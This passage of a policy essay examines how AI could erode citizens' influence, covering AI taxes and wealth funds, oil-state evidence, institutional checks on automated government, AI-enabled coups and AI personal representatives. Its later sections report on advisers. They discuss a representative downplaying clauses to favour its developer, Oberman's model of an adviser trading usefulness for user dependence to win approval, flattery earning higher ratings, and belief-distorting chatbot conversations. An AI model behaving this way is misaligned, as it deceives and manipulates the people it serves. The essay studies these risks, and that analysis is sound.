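Norway's much larger fund shows how a state can use shares to gain real influence over companies. It held 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, with 72.1 percent in equities, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026). In those six months the fund voted on 76,000 proposals at 7,000 shareholder meetings. Its managers, rather than individual Norwegians, exercise this influence, and it may be getting weaker. In its *GPFG half-year results 2026* (2026), the same organisation warned that shareholders' rights are declining around the world, with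 fewer votes and less chance to hold boards to account.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something closer to Norway's model for AI. Osmonbekov reports that Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a portion of the companies through shares. A stake that large could bring control as well as income. Who votes the shares would then matter more than the dividend. If the government voted them all, it would gain a great deal of power over AI, and citizens could use that power only through elections.

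Davidson has sketched a scheme in which the state would give everyone money raised from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. After the initial grants, people would have a permanent income without new redistribution every year. This is closer to ownership than Alaska's dividend, since each person would have an account in their own name.

The spending rule protects people's income but not their share of the economy. Suppose capital returns 10 percent a year and all other owners reinvest everything. Someone who spends the whole return has a stake that stays the same size while total wealth grows almost elevenfold in 25 years, so their share falls by about 91 percent. Someone who spends half the return and reinvests the other half still loses about 69 percent of their share. To keep the same share, a stakeholder would have to spend nothing, and rich people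 can come much closer to that than people who live on their stake.

### Taxing the use of AI

New funds and stakes need money, and taxes on wages may not supply it. Irwin, Wu and Barez use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of the whole economy:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and labour receives 60 percent of income, income tax can raise at most about 46 percent of GDP, whatever the rate. That maximum falls to 26 percent if labour's share falls to 30 percent, and to under 10 percent if labour's share falls to 10 percent.

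Ramzanali lists 34 alternatives, from levies on data centres and chips to a tax on layoffs. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, which is one argument for taxing sales or use instead of profits.

Irwin, Wu and Barez define a token tax as a surcharge on the tokens that a model processes, collected at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 percent, the AI company would owe 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The customer's country would collect the money even if the data centre is abroad, so countries with no AI industry would benefit too. Small companies would be exempt.

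Measuring the tokens is the difficult part. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also varies by language. A company could split text in a way that lowers the count, secretly run a different model from the one it declares, or conceal the tokens that a model uses while reasoning before it answers. Irwin, Wu and Barez therefore want the cloud companies that supply computing power to check the figures in up to three steps:

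1. The cloud company compares the AI company's reported tokens with its own logs, without seeing inside the model.
2. If that fails, the tax office charges a standard amount for that type of model. A company that reports 400 tokens for a request would pay for 1,000 if 1,000 is the average.
3. If that fails too, an auditor gets access to the process that generates the text.

The first two steps don't work reliably yet, as the paper acknowledges, so an auditor would need inside access, which companies resist because it exposes trade secrets. The scheme is also weak where the cloud company and the AI company are the same firm. When a business runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, there is no seller to tax. The paper suggests finding such businesses through an international register of advanced chips, which would be a very large undertaking just to collect a sales tax.

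Some of this effort may be unnecessary, because a tax office can usually calculate a percentage tax from the bill, as it does for other sales taxes. Token counts matter mainly when there is no market price to tax, for example because a company gives its chatbot away or sells cheaply to a subsidiary. A percentage tax also weakens the paper's argument that taxing tokens is better than taxing computation because a more efficient model would still owe the same tax on the same output. That argument holds for a fixed charge per token, but a 10 percent surcharge halves if competition halves the price.

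The exemption for business customers is a more serious problem. Irwin, Wu and Barez want to tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. Taken literally, this would tax a student who asks a chatbot about history but not an insurer that replaces its claims department with AI. The exemption does little to remove the incentive to automate, though it may be sensible tax design, since the insurer's customers could pay tax on their policies.

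Even a tax on the insurer would protect few jobs where AI is much cheaper. If a person processes a claim for $20 and an AI system does it for $2, a 10 percent tax raises the cost of using AI to $2.20. The tax would affect the insurer's choice only where the two costs are already close.

*H.R. 10044*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses a different design. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it in August 2026, and the House sent it to committee. According to PolicyRisk's *HR10044*, the bill would impose a yearly tax on those who develop, modify or sell access to qualifying models. They would pay the larger of two amounts, either 2 percent of the market value of the tokens they process or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with related companies. A company that processes tokens worth $10 billion but earns only $6 billion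 from AI, perhaps because many users pay nothing, would owe $200 million, because the revenue calculation gives only $180 million. Using the larger amount makes the tax harder to avoid by cutting prices or moving sales to an affiliate.

Those rates apply while unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5 percent, and they rise as unemployment does. Tying the rates to unemployment makes sense while nobody knows how much work AI will replace, though it would miss workers who move to worse-paid jobs. The starting rate would raise only $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue, while the federal government collects about $5 trillion a year.

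The money would fund a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care. These jobs would give people more leverage than cheques would. Parents need child care, for example, so the people who provide it can make demands. But if the government creates a job mainly to give someone a wage, it can cut that job as easily as it could cut a grant.

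### When people depend on the state

Funds, stakes and taxes all shift responsibility for people's incomes from the economy to the state, which becomes "more load-bearing", in Kulveit's phrase. Workers now receive most of their income because employers need them, and the government mainly enforces contracts and collects tax. If wages disappear, the same people will rely on the government to tax AI companies, protect ownership and distribute the money.

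Davidson asked why this would be new, since property already depends completely on the state. The participant who answered for Kulveit pointed out that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. Wages limit the damage that a bad government, a fraud or a market crash can do. Like the pensioner, a population that lives on dividends and grants lacks this protection, and it depends on every future government to keep its income safe.

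The state's incentives change too. Suppose taxes on labour fall from 75 percent of a government's revenue to 15 percent. A month-long general strike would then cost the government about 1 percent of a year's revenue, down from about 6 percent. If five AI companies pay half of all taxes, together they could withhold far more than the entire workforce could, and they can threaten to move abroad. Irwin, Wu and Barez fear that governments funded by AI will neglect their citizens, as some oil-funded governments do, and want a token tax in place before that happens. But the tax would contribute to the change they fear by giving governments an income that doesn't depend on people working. Most people would still be worse off without it, because they would lose their wages and get nothing in return.

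How the government pays people can reduce the danger. Alaska's governor could halve the dividend with a veto because it was a budget item, but could not spend the fund's principal, which the state constitution protects. The fund's trustees want an amendment that would also protect a steady yearly withdrawal for dividends and public services. The amendment would make the fund safer, but legislators could still cut the dividend if they kept the power to divide the money.

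Accounts in people's own names would probably be safer than payments from a government budget, since the government would have to take money from each holder instead of quietly paying everyone less. The accounts would still last only as long as courts enforced people's rights to them. People are in a much stronger position to demand such accounts and legal protection for them while employers and the Treasury still need their work.

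## Votes, state dependence on citizens, and institutional checks

Voters can remove a government that cuts their income, so the vote is the main protection left to people who have no labour to withhold. But a vote works only if officials count the ballots honestly, the losing side leaves office, and police and soldiers take orders from the winners. The law requires all of this. A leader who wanted to break the law has always needed many people to help, but AI could reduce that number to a handful.

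### What a state needs from its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that states' dependence on their citizens does more than elections to keep governments in line with what people want. They think the need for educated workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, about two generations after authoritarian governments there began investing in education.

Replacing workers with AI makes a state less dependent on its citizens for taxes. Replacing soldiers and officials weakens a more direct form of dependence. A government has to treat its security forces and their families well enough that they don't overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Soldiers can also refuse a particular order, alone or as a unit, and officials can resist more quietly by delaying, leaking or resigning.

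When an order needs fewer people to carry it out, fewer have the chance to stop it, which can make it much more likely to succeed. Suppose a minister needs 50 officials to help falsify an election, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along is about 8 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance rises to 77 percent. Real officials watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others, or frightened officials may all comply.

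Governments would have good reasons to automate these jobs. An AI official that the government can control would take no bribes, apply the rules the same way in every office and build no following of its own. Most people would welcome that at the tax office. But preventing officials from building independent power also removes a means of resisting illegal orders.

Pensioners pose a real difficulty for the view that the power of votes depends on how useful citizens are to the state. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. The difficulty is smaller than it looks, because pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials whom governments do need, and who are their children and expect to be old themselves, and nobody has seen how a government treats voters when it needs almost none of them.

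In the interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud said states can tolerate protest today because most people have jobs to go to and can't block roads all day. If 30 or 40 percent of people had no work and plenty of energy, he thinks the state would restrict protest, because it would collapse if they stayed as free to protest as they are now. It would also have less reason to let people move around freely, since it would no longer need them to get to work. Wiblin saw a tension in this, since those people would have more time than ever to make trouble, and AI systems to help them. Duvenaud agreed, and said their strength as activists would provoke the crackdown.

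The crackdown's success would depend on who carries it out. A human police force would struggle to contain a third of the population, and many officers would have relatives in the crowd. Duvenaud's forecast is much more plausible for a state that has already automated surveillance and policing, so the order of events matters. If mass unemployment came before policing was automated, it might lead to large concessions.

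### What oil states show

Some governments already fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Political scientists call them rentier states because they depend on rents, meaning large payments from abroad, usually for oil. (These are unrelated to agency rents.) If a state becomes less accountable when it stops needing its citizens' money, oil states should be less democratic than similar countries without oil.

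*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) gives several reasons to expect this. People who pay little tax may demand less say in how the government spends its money. The government can also buy support with jobs and favours, or pay for a larger security force. Growth from oil may not bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy, such as more education and more specialised work. The tax link matters most for AI, but specialists dispute it. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

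To test the general claim, Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10. He compared that score with fuel exports as a share of the economy five years earlier, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and the state's earlier score. A rise of one standard deviation in reliance on oil was associated with a fall of 0.49 points over five years. For a state as reliant as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of the economy, the associated fall was about 1.5 points.

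Farm exports had no such effect. Ross suggests this is because farming employs far more people and the money goes mostly to private sellers, while oil needs few workers and pays the state. The contrast fits the worry about AI well, since a data centre is much more like an oil field than a farm in both respects.

The main weakness of the study is that it compares countries that differ in many ways besides oil. A monarchy with a strong army, for example, might have stayed undemocratic even without oil. Researchers can address this by comparing each country only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of any difference between countries that stays constant. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that the oil result was no longer statistically significant.

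In 2011, Haber and Menaldo ran a much larger test based on that objection. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time and found no sign that oil or minerals hold back democracy. In their main model, oil income was even associated with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant states individually, and only eight followed the pattern the theory predicts.

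In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effects because few countries produced much of it. No country produced as much as $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better terms, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974.

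When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, the harmful effect appeared, even when they compared each country with itself over time. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After that, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. This also addresses the count of 53 states. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved further and faster, so the oil states' progress doesn't show that oil was harmless.

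The reply is persuasive about the timing of oil's effect on democracy, but less so about its size and cause. On a 100-point democracy scale, a one standard deviation rise in oil income lowers the score by 1 point over five years if the break is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. They also acknowledge that they can't prove the shift of profits to governments caused the change, because the records of nationalisation aren't good enough.

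Later work tends to support a real effect, with important exceptions. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varies considerably by region and type of institution. However, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* found no robust long-run effect on three standard measures of democracy and freedom.

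Sceptics also suspect that bad government leads to more oil production, rather than the other way round. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, answers that investors avoid badly governed countries, so those countries find and extract less oil than they otherwise would. If so, the usual comparisons understate oil's harm.

That review separates oil's effect on authoritarian governments from its effect on democracies, a distinction that matters more for AI than the overall average. Good evidence shows that oil keeps authoritarian governments in power. Of the 104 countries that started out under authoritarian rule, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic between 1960 and 2008. The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is mixed. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, others find no such benefit, and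 a few find that the effect depends on how rich and well governed the country is.

Norway is the usual example of an oil-reliant country whose democracy suffered no visible harm. Its fuel exports came to about 13 percent of its economy in 1995, which put it among the twenty most oil-reliant states in Ross's data. Ross's model predicts something like this, because the same amount of oil does less damage to democracy in a richer country. In an imaginary country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score by 0.93 points if income is $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

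Norway was also a democracy long before it found oil. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had an oil shock with a weighted mix of countries that had been similar beforehand but had no shock. Democracy mostly declined in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. The sample is small, but the finding agrees with the broader evidence that oil helps to preserve whatever kind of government a country already has.

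### A state funded by AI profits

The oil evidence is mildly reassuring for today's democracies, because it suggests that a well-established democracy could get a large part of its revenue from AI companies and remain a democracy. It is more worrying for people under authoritarian governments, which could use AI revenue to delay reform for decades.

It also suggests that the political effects of AI wealth depend a good deal on who collects the profits. Oil seems to have done its political damage once governments, rather than foreign companies, received the money. A government that taxes AI lightly would therefore not become much like an oil state, though the companies could use the wealth they keep to influence politics. A government that took half of the largest AI companies, as Senator Sanders has proposed, would be more like an oil state. This is a problem for anyone who wants the state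 to replace lost wages.

The comparison fails on the most important point, however, because oil can replace taxpayers but has never replaced soldiers or judges. Norwegians kept working after the oil came. They still staffed the ministries, courts and army, and most still paid income tax. Even the Gulf governments, which need little tax from their citizens, need people to serve as police and run prisons. An advanced AI system might replace all of these people as well as taxpayers, and no existing group of countries could be used to test what would happen.

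Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive once it has a source of money other than its citizens. However, Norway's officials and voters remained important while the oil money arrived, and its success may have depended on them. The case is therefore poor evidence about a democracy that no longer needs people for anything.

### Checks on a government that uses AI

If a state comes to depend less on its citizens, rules and institutions have to do more to preserve citizens' influence. The proposals differ in what they would prevent and in who could reverse them.

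| Check | What it blocks | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| People in posts that can refuse | Orders that staff would find plainly wrong | The executive, by automating the post or filling it with loyalists |
| Control of government AI split between branches | One office turning every system to its own use | A party that controls all the branches |
| Government AI that refuses illegal orders | Illegal orders, however many are given | Anyone who can retrain or replace the system, or change the law |
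| Faster courts and legislatures | Changes that are complete before anyone can object | A legislative majority, or an executive that ignores rulings |

Suppose a president orders the treasury to stop paying grants in districts that voted for the opposition. An AI payments system could carry out the order in a second. A law could require a named official in each region to approve any order that cuts off a whole group of people, with payments continuing until the official signs. The official would need to know what the order does and be protected from dismissal for refusing it.

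Such posts work only if there are few decisions to approve. An official who has five seconds for each case gets through 5,760 in an eight-hour day, and will approve nearly all of them unread. It makes more sense to reserve human approval for the orders a would-be dictator needs, such as orders to use force, detain people, change the conduct of an election or cut off money to a group. A state could automate routine work around these posts and lose little speed.

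The military case is harder because a rival's automated forces may act faster than a human chain of command. Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of competition to push states towards giving AI more authority. But the need for speed applies to defence against a foreign attack, not to sending troops into the country's own cities, where an hour's delay to let officers consider the order usually does little harm. A country could set different rules for the two uses, provided that its leaders couldn't relabel one as the other.

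**Control by more than one branch.** The executive could run the government's AI systems, but the legislature would have to approve any change to their standing instructions, and a court could read the records and suspend a system. No single office could then secretly turn the systems against its opponents. The arrangement would also slow honest corrections, because an executive that found a fault would need another branch's approval to fix it.

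A formal division of control between branches would achieve little if the other branches couldn't understand what they were approving. Kulveit and colleagues warn that reviewing AI decisions may require more AI. If a parliamentary committee relies on the ministry's own system to explain the ministry's instructions, its review isn't independent. Courts and legislatures would need their own technical staff and AI systems from a different supplier. They would also need budgets that the executive can't cut. Courts and auditors have long faced this problem, and constitutions can address it.

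None of this helps if one party controls every branch of government. People outside government would then need to see changes to the AI systems' standing instructions. A public register of those instructions, with secret entries only for narrow matters such as military plans, would at least let newspapers and opposition parties notice when the wording changed before an election.

**Systems that follow the law.** O'Keefe and others have argued for law-following AI, which would refuse illegal orders as a conscientious official does. In government, these refusals would partly make up for those lost as AI replaces human staff. A minister can usually find some official willing to carry out an illegal order, but a law-following system used in every office would refuse in all of them. This uniformity is also dangerous, because one successful change to the system would remove the refusal everywhere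 at once.

A harder problem is deciding whether an order is legal. An order to shoot peaceful protesters is easy to classify, but an order to close a third of the polling stations "for maintenance" may be legal in form and meant to decide an election. An AI system that asked a court about every doubtful order would need courts that answer quickly, and one that relied on the government's own lawyers would provide hardly any check. A parliament can also change the law before the order is given. Human officials sometimes refuse legal orders they find indecent, and requiring AI systems to obey the law doesn't reproduce that.

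A system that can refuse orders may also wrongly refuse an elected government, which has a fair claim to have its lawful policies carried out. This is a reason to limit refusals to a short list and to let a court overrule them in public.

Refusal to cooperate matters most when a small group tries to seize the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger. A coup has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the country running. If the plotters control AI systems that can do both, they need to win over far fewer people. They may not need to be generals, since the staff who maintain a military AI system could be in a better position to seize power than its official commander.

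Each of the checks above would help against a coup, but a coup leaves little time for outside correction. A court that takes a week to suspend a system could not stop plotters who need one night. The protection has to be in place beforehand. For example, military systems could come from several suppliers and be under separate commands, with no system able to disable the others, and technical controls could require two people from different organisations to change a system's instructions. With a single supplier and a single set of access codes, someone who corrupted one system would have corrupted all of them.

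**Legal duties of oversight.** Some of this has begun to enter law and diplomacy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out a duty of human oversight, and in November 2026 Britain made a non-binding call for humans to keep control of AI. But even a binding duty to have a person oversee a system is different from a duty to keep a person whose refusal stops it, and an agency could meet the first with an inattentive clerk watching a screen.

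Duvenaud doubts that such promises will last. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud predicted that politicians will campaign on keeping humans in the loop, win, and then find that competition with other countries leaves them no workable way to do it. Voters would then choose a candidate who promised it more firmly, with the same result. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more valuable a forbidden use is, the more people gain by evading the rule. The prediction seems too sweeping for the few posts that matter most in a coup, where a human check costs little. It is more convincing for ordinary administration, where removing people brings large, continuous savings.

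**Faster and more representative procedures.** In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine worry that an executive with AI could act so much faster than courts and legislatures that they could not effectively check it, even if they kept all their powers. For example, a ministry might rewrite 10,000 benefit rules in an afternoon, and people would have to live under them for the 18 months a legal challenge takes.

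Courts could use AI to sort filings and find precedents, which would shorten the wait. A simpler remedy is to slow the executive, for instance by delaying automated rule changes that affect many people until a court has had time to hear an objection. A legislature could also make such changes expire unless it confirms them. Either rule shifts the burden of delay from citizens to the government, giving ministers a reason to fund faster courts.

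To make government more representative, Drago and Laine suggest software that collects detailed opinions from very many citizens. An early example is Talk to the City, from the AI Objectives Institute. A minister could use such software to learn why people in one region oppose a hospital merger, while an ordinary poll would give only a percentage. Drago and Laine also want AI to track what governments do, for example by working out which companies lobbied for a bill and what they probably changed in it.

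Tracking of this kind can expose a corrupt bargain, so it is a modest check in itself. Collecting opinions is a weaker check, because a minister who doesn't need the public can ignore an excellent account of what it wants. A government could even use the collected opinions to find out where opposition is growing.

More direct power would make voters harder to ignore, but Kulveit and colleagues are not sure direct democracy would serve people better. If AI systems increasingly shape what people read and believe, a state that follows public opinion more closely is easier to steer by changing that opinion. A slower procedure, such as a second vote some months after the first, would be somewhat less responsive but would give people time to argue and to notice if someone had misled them.

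All of these checks are most likely to disappear in an emergency. Drago and Laine expect that a large attack carried out with AI, or by an AI system acting on its own, would lead governments to concentrate control over the technology. They cite the historian Robert Higgs, who argued that powers a government acquires in a crisis tend to outlast it. Many people would support such a step, and some of it might be justified. A legislature can decide in advance which checks the government may suspend in an emergency and for how long. If the suspension ends after 60 days unless the legislature votes to renew it, the government has to win that vote to keep its new powers, at a time when there are still officials and soldiers who would notice if it kept them without winning.

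## Measures that serve both agendas: AI representatives and tests for hidden loyalties

Votes, strikes and lawsuits protect people only if they notice a threat in time and know how to respond. An AI representative, which advises one person and acts in that person's interests, could help with both. For example, it might read a 900-page bill, find a clause that ends automatic appeals against benefit cuts, and tell a claimant which committee will vote on it and when.

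An AI representative is an agent, so it can fail its user in the same ways as other agents. It might miss a clause that lets an AI system decide claims, or play the clause down because its developer sells that system. Oversight tools and better contracts address these faults. But a representative could also follow every instruction and do nothing to preserve its user's influence, if the user only asks it to book flights and fill in forms. To preserve that influence, it has to watch for changes that would give the user less say, and the user must still have a vote, a job or some other means of responding.

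### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* proposes AI representatives that would advise people on how to advance their interests, and pursue those interests directly when asked. They could invest a user's savings as competitively as larger investors do. They would also warn shareholders about to lose control of a company, or voters about to lose control of a democracy. Greenblatt thinks this would resolve most of the problem if people had such representatives early, while they still have power. He wrote the proposal in about an hour and a half, and it leaves out many details, including who would pay.

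Greenblatt also wants a law or an industry norm that would require AI companies to let outside firms fine-tune their models, which means training them further to change how they behave. Inspectors would check that the access was real and that the company had not tampered with it. Alternatively, the company would hand its models to secure third parties that would run the service. Many firms could then compete to offer the version that serves its users most faithfully. A trade union, for instance, could offer its members a representative built on the same model their employer uses.

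Telecoms regulators took a similar approach when they required network owners to carry rivals' services. The AI company might resist this less than a law forcing it to publish its model, because it would still earn money whenever someone used the model. Keeping the model on secure computers would also make it harder to remove its safeguards against helping people build biological weapons.

One commenter doubted that fine-tuning would achieve much, arguing that models are already trained to be helpful and that AI companies get their power from their profits and from having better models than the public. Another replied that competition among fine-tuning firms could take some of those profits. The first commenter is probably right that fine-tuning access alone would leave AI companies very powerful. But it would let people choose who trains their representative, which matters most when the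 representative has to give advice that its developer would dislike. Greenblatt also wants companies to release new models more often, which would narrow the gap between the public's models and the ones companies use internally.

Safeguards against misuse could become a means of control. A rule that stops an AI representative from helping with weapons could later be extended to stop it from helping to organise an unlawful strike. Greenblatt wants companies to follow a set misuse standard and otherwise sell access without terms that give the companies substantial control. A short public list of forbidden uses, which only a legislature could extend, would make the rule harder to abuse.

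### Whether loyal representatives would be enough

The case that representatives would be enough has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone has a representative that is loyal to them and can compete with the systems that other people and organisations use.
2. The representative notices when its user is about to lose influence and says so.
3. The user listens.
4. Users can act together, and they have enough leverage to change the outcome.
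5. Therefore people prevent most influence erosion.

Kulveit and colleagues recommended AI delegates of this kind in their paper on gradual disempowerment. But in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit argues that they would help only somewhat, because companies and states would have representatives too. It is hard to see how individuals could get loyal AI systems while governments and AI companies went without. Some of these organisations could also afford far more computing power than individuals could.

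Large organisations already have better lawyers than most people who sue them. Kulveit thinks AI would make the imbalance worse. Today, a company often can't reason better than its best employee, so a clever opponent can still win. A company that can buy as much AI reasoning as it wants doesn't have this limit, while its opponent may have only a cheap model.

Early experiments support part of this argument. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, who had $100 each, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a parallel experiment, kept secret from participants, in which some people were represented by the company's best model at the time and others by its smallest. People with the stronger model got better results, and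 those with the weaker one did not notice their disadvantage, so they had no reason to look for a better representative.

A slightly weaker AI negotiator can lose a person only a little in each deal and still noticeably slow how fast they build wealth. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 percent more than buyers with a strong one. Consider someone who normally spends $90 of every $100 they earn. If they paid 2 percent more for everything, they would spend $91.80 on the same things, and their savings would fall from $10 to $8.20, or by 18 percent.

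Guaranteeing everyone a competent representative would prevent the worst losses. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested agents that negotiated supply contracts. In one version of the test, one side accepted a loss in 22.4 percent of agreed deals among the weakest group of models, 0.6 percent among mid-tier models, and none among the best. A mid-tier representative could therefore protect people from most plainly bad contracts, although a stronger opponent might still get better terms.

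*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses this kind of baseline service, along with credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability could work in a market with many sellers, but it would not help a tenant whose town has one large landlord, or a citizen in a dispute with the tax office. The paper also points out that AI agents could reduce the power that online platforms already have over their users.

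These experiments involved prices and contracts, so they provide little evidence about long political disputes in which a government's AI systems try to persuade a citizen's AI representative. Kulveit's research group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of different strengths but had to stop almost entirely for lack of money. Even if everyone had an equally capable representative, wealth would remain unequal, and one commenter expected the richest to gain most because some profitable strategies require a lot of capital.

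### Loyalty to the state, and warnings that come in time

Someone has to train the representatives and pay for computing power for users who can't afford it. A commenter on Greenblatt's proposal feared that governments or other powerful groups would take over any central system that did this. A government could impose the reasonable-sounding rule that every representative must put the law ahead of its user's instructions, and then change the law in its own favor.

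The most convincing reply was that powerful people compete with each other. Politicians and companies have different interests, and those who want to change a law usually need support from others who don't share theirs. Some would gain by protecting the representatives' independence. This is a good answer for a country where power often changes hands, because a party that corrupts the system could later face it in opposition. It is much less reassuring where one party controls everything. Several independent suppliers would help in either case, because a government would have to pressure all of them.

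A representative's warning must also come early enough to be useful. The same commenter saw a dilemma: companies and governments with skilled staff will get more out of AI than ordinary people can until it is so capable that the user's skill no longer matters, but by then employers won't need those people as workers.

But the dilemma assumes that AI replaces people as soon as it can advise them well. Employers take time to reorganise, and spotting a threat is often easier than doing someone's job. An AI representative that couldn't run a company could still notice that the company's new shares for founders carry ten votes each. Representatives are likely to give better warnings about a particular bill, contract or change in voting rights than about a slow, general drift away from human control, because there is no agreed measure of people's influence.

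### When people rely too much on advice

People might ignore a representative's good warning, or they might come to accept whatever it says. *Who's in Charge?* has the largest body of evidence on this. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, including two of Kulveit's co-authors, used an automated method to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

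They looked for conversations that could distort what users believed, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. An example of severe distortion is confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts the ratings as close even when one is "moderate" and the other "severe".

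| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | under 1% |

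Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of 0.076 percent, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 of them. Users often encouraged the pattern by asking Claude who was right in a quarrel, or by having it write messages to a partner that they then sent unchanged. Some immediately expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm positively more often than average. Users who had acted against their values often showed signs of regret, and they gave positive ratings less often than average. Those who had adopted distorted beliefs gave positive ratings more often than average, which makes sense because people can't complain about an error they haven't noticed.

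Firms in Greenblatt's market for fine-tuned models would compete to satisfy users, and a representative that flatters users might get higher ratings and win more customers than one that tells them they are wrong. However, there is some evidence against a strong effect. The researchers selected answers to 360 artificial prompts using a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which responses people prefer. Stronger selection had little effect on how many answers were harmful.

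The potential for harm in the rated conversations also rose over the year to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The researchers could not identify the cause. More vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses most of what people did afterwards. It measures threats to individual judgement and does not show that people as a whole are losing influence.

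### How advice could create dependence

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how an adviser might gain control without acting itself. In each round, the adviser gives either its most useful answer or a slightly less useful one that encourages dependence. Reliance is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, which increases with reliance.

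In Oberman's example, the first message that encourages dependence costs the adviser 0.1 points of approval immediately. It also raises reliance from zero to 1 percent, which brings 0.01 points in every later round. The adviser values each round 5 percent less than the one before, so over n rounds the message brings in

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹).

This comes to about 0.097 over 15 rounds and 0.102 over 16. The message costs 0.1, so it is worth sending only if the conversation lasts at least 16 rounds.

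The calculation is correct, but the sudden change at 16 rounds has only a small effect. In a conversation of that length, the adviser sends only one such message, and reliance rises by one percentage point. The effect is much larger if the relationship continues indefinitely and reliance never fades. The adviser then sends about 64 of these messages, and the person ends up following its advice about 47 percent of the time.

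The figures are illustrative, and the model assumes that a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. This leaves out the important possibility that people use good advice to make a better plan of their own. Still, the model gives a clear reason why an adviser could be safe in short conversations but acquire a motive to build dependence in long ones.

This is a problem for representatives, which need a long memory to understand their users. Clearing the memory often enough removes the motive in the model, but would also make the representative much less useful. Limiting how much of a person's behaviour can follow the advice reduces their future losses, but doesn't recover what they have already lost. Oberman adds that people may lose the ability to manage alone, which neither measure prevents.

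A better remedy would be to change the reward, because in Oberman's formula the motive disappears if approval no longer rises with reliance. Instead of asking users whether they liked an answer, developers could ask them to judge old advice after seeing its results and an independent second opinion. This would be slower and more expensive, and it would work only if the second opinion came from a system with different training.

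### Acting together with something to bargain with

Kulveit expects organisations to coordinate better than individuals, even if both have equally capable AI systems. A company can design its systems to share information and pursue one strategy, while individuals' AI representatives serve people who disagree. One commenter replied that AI representatives whose users share values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do.

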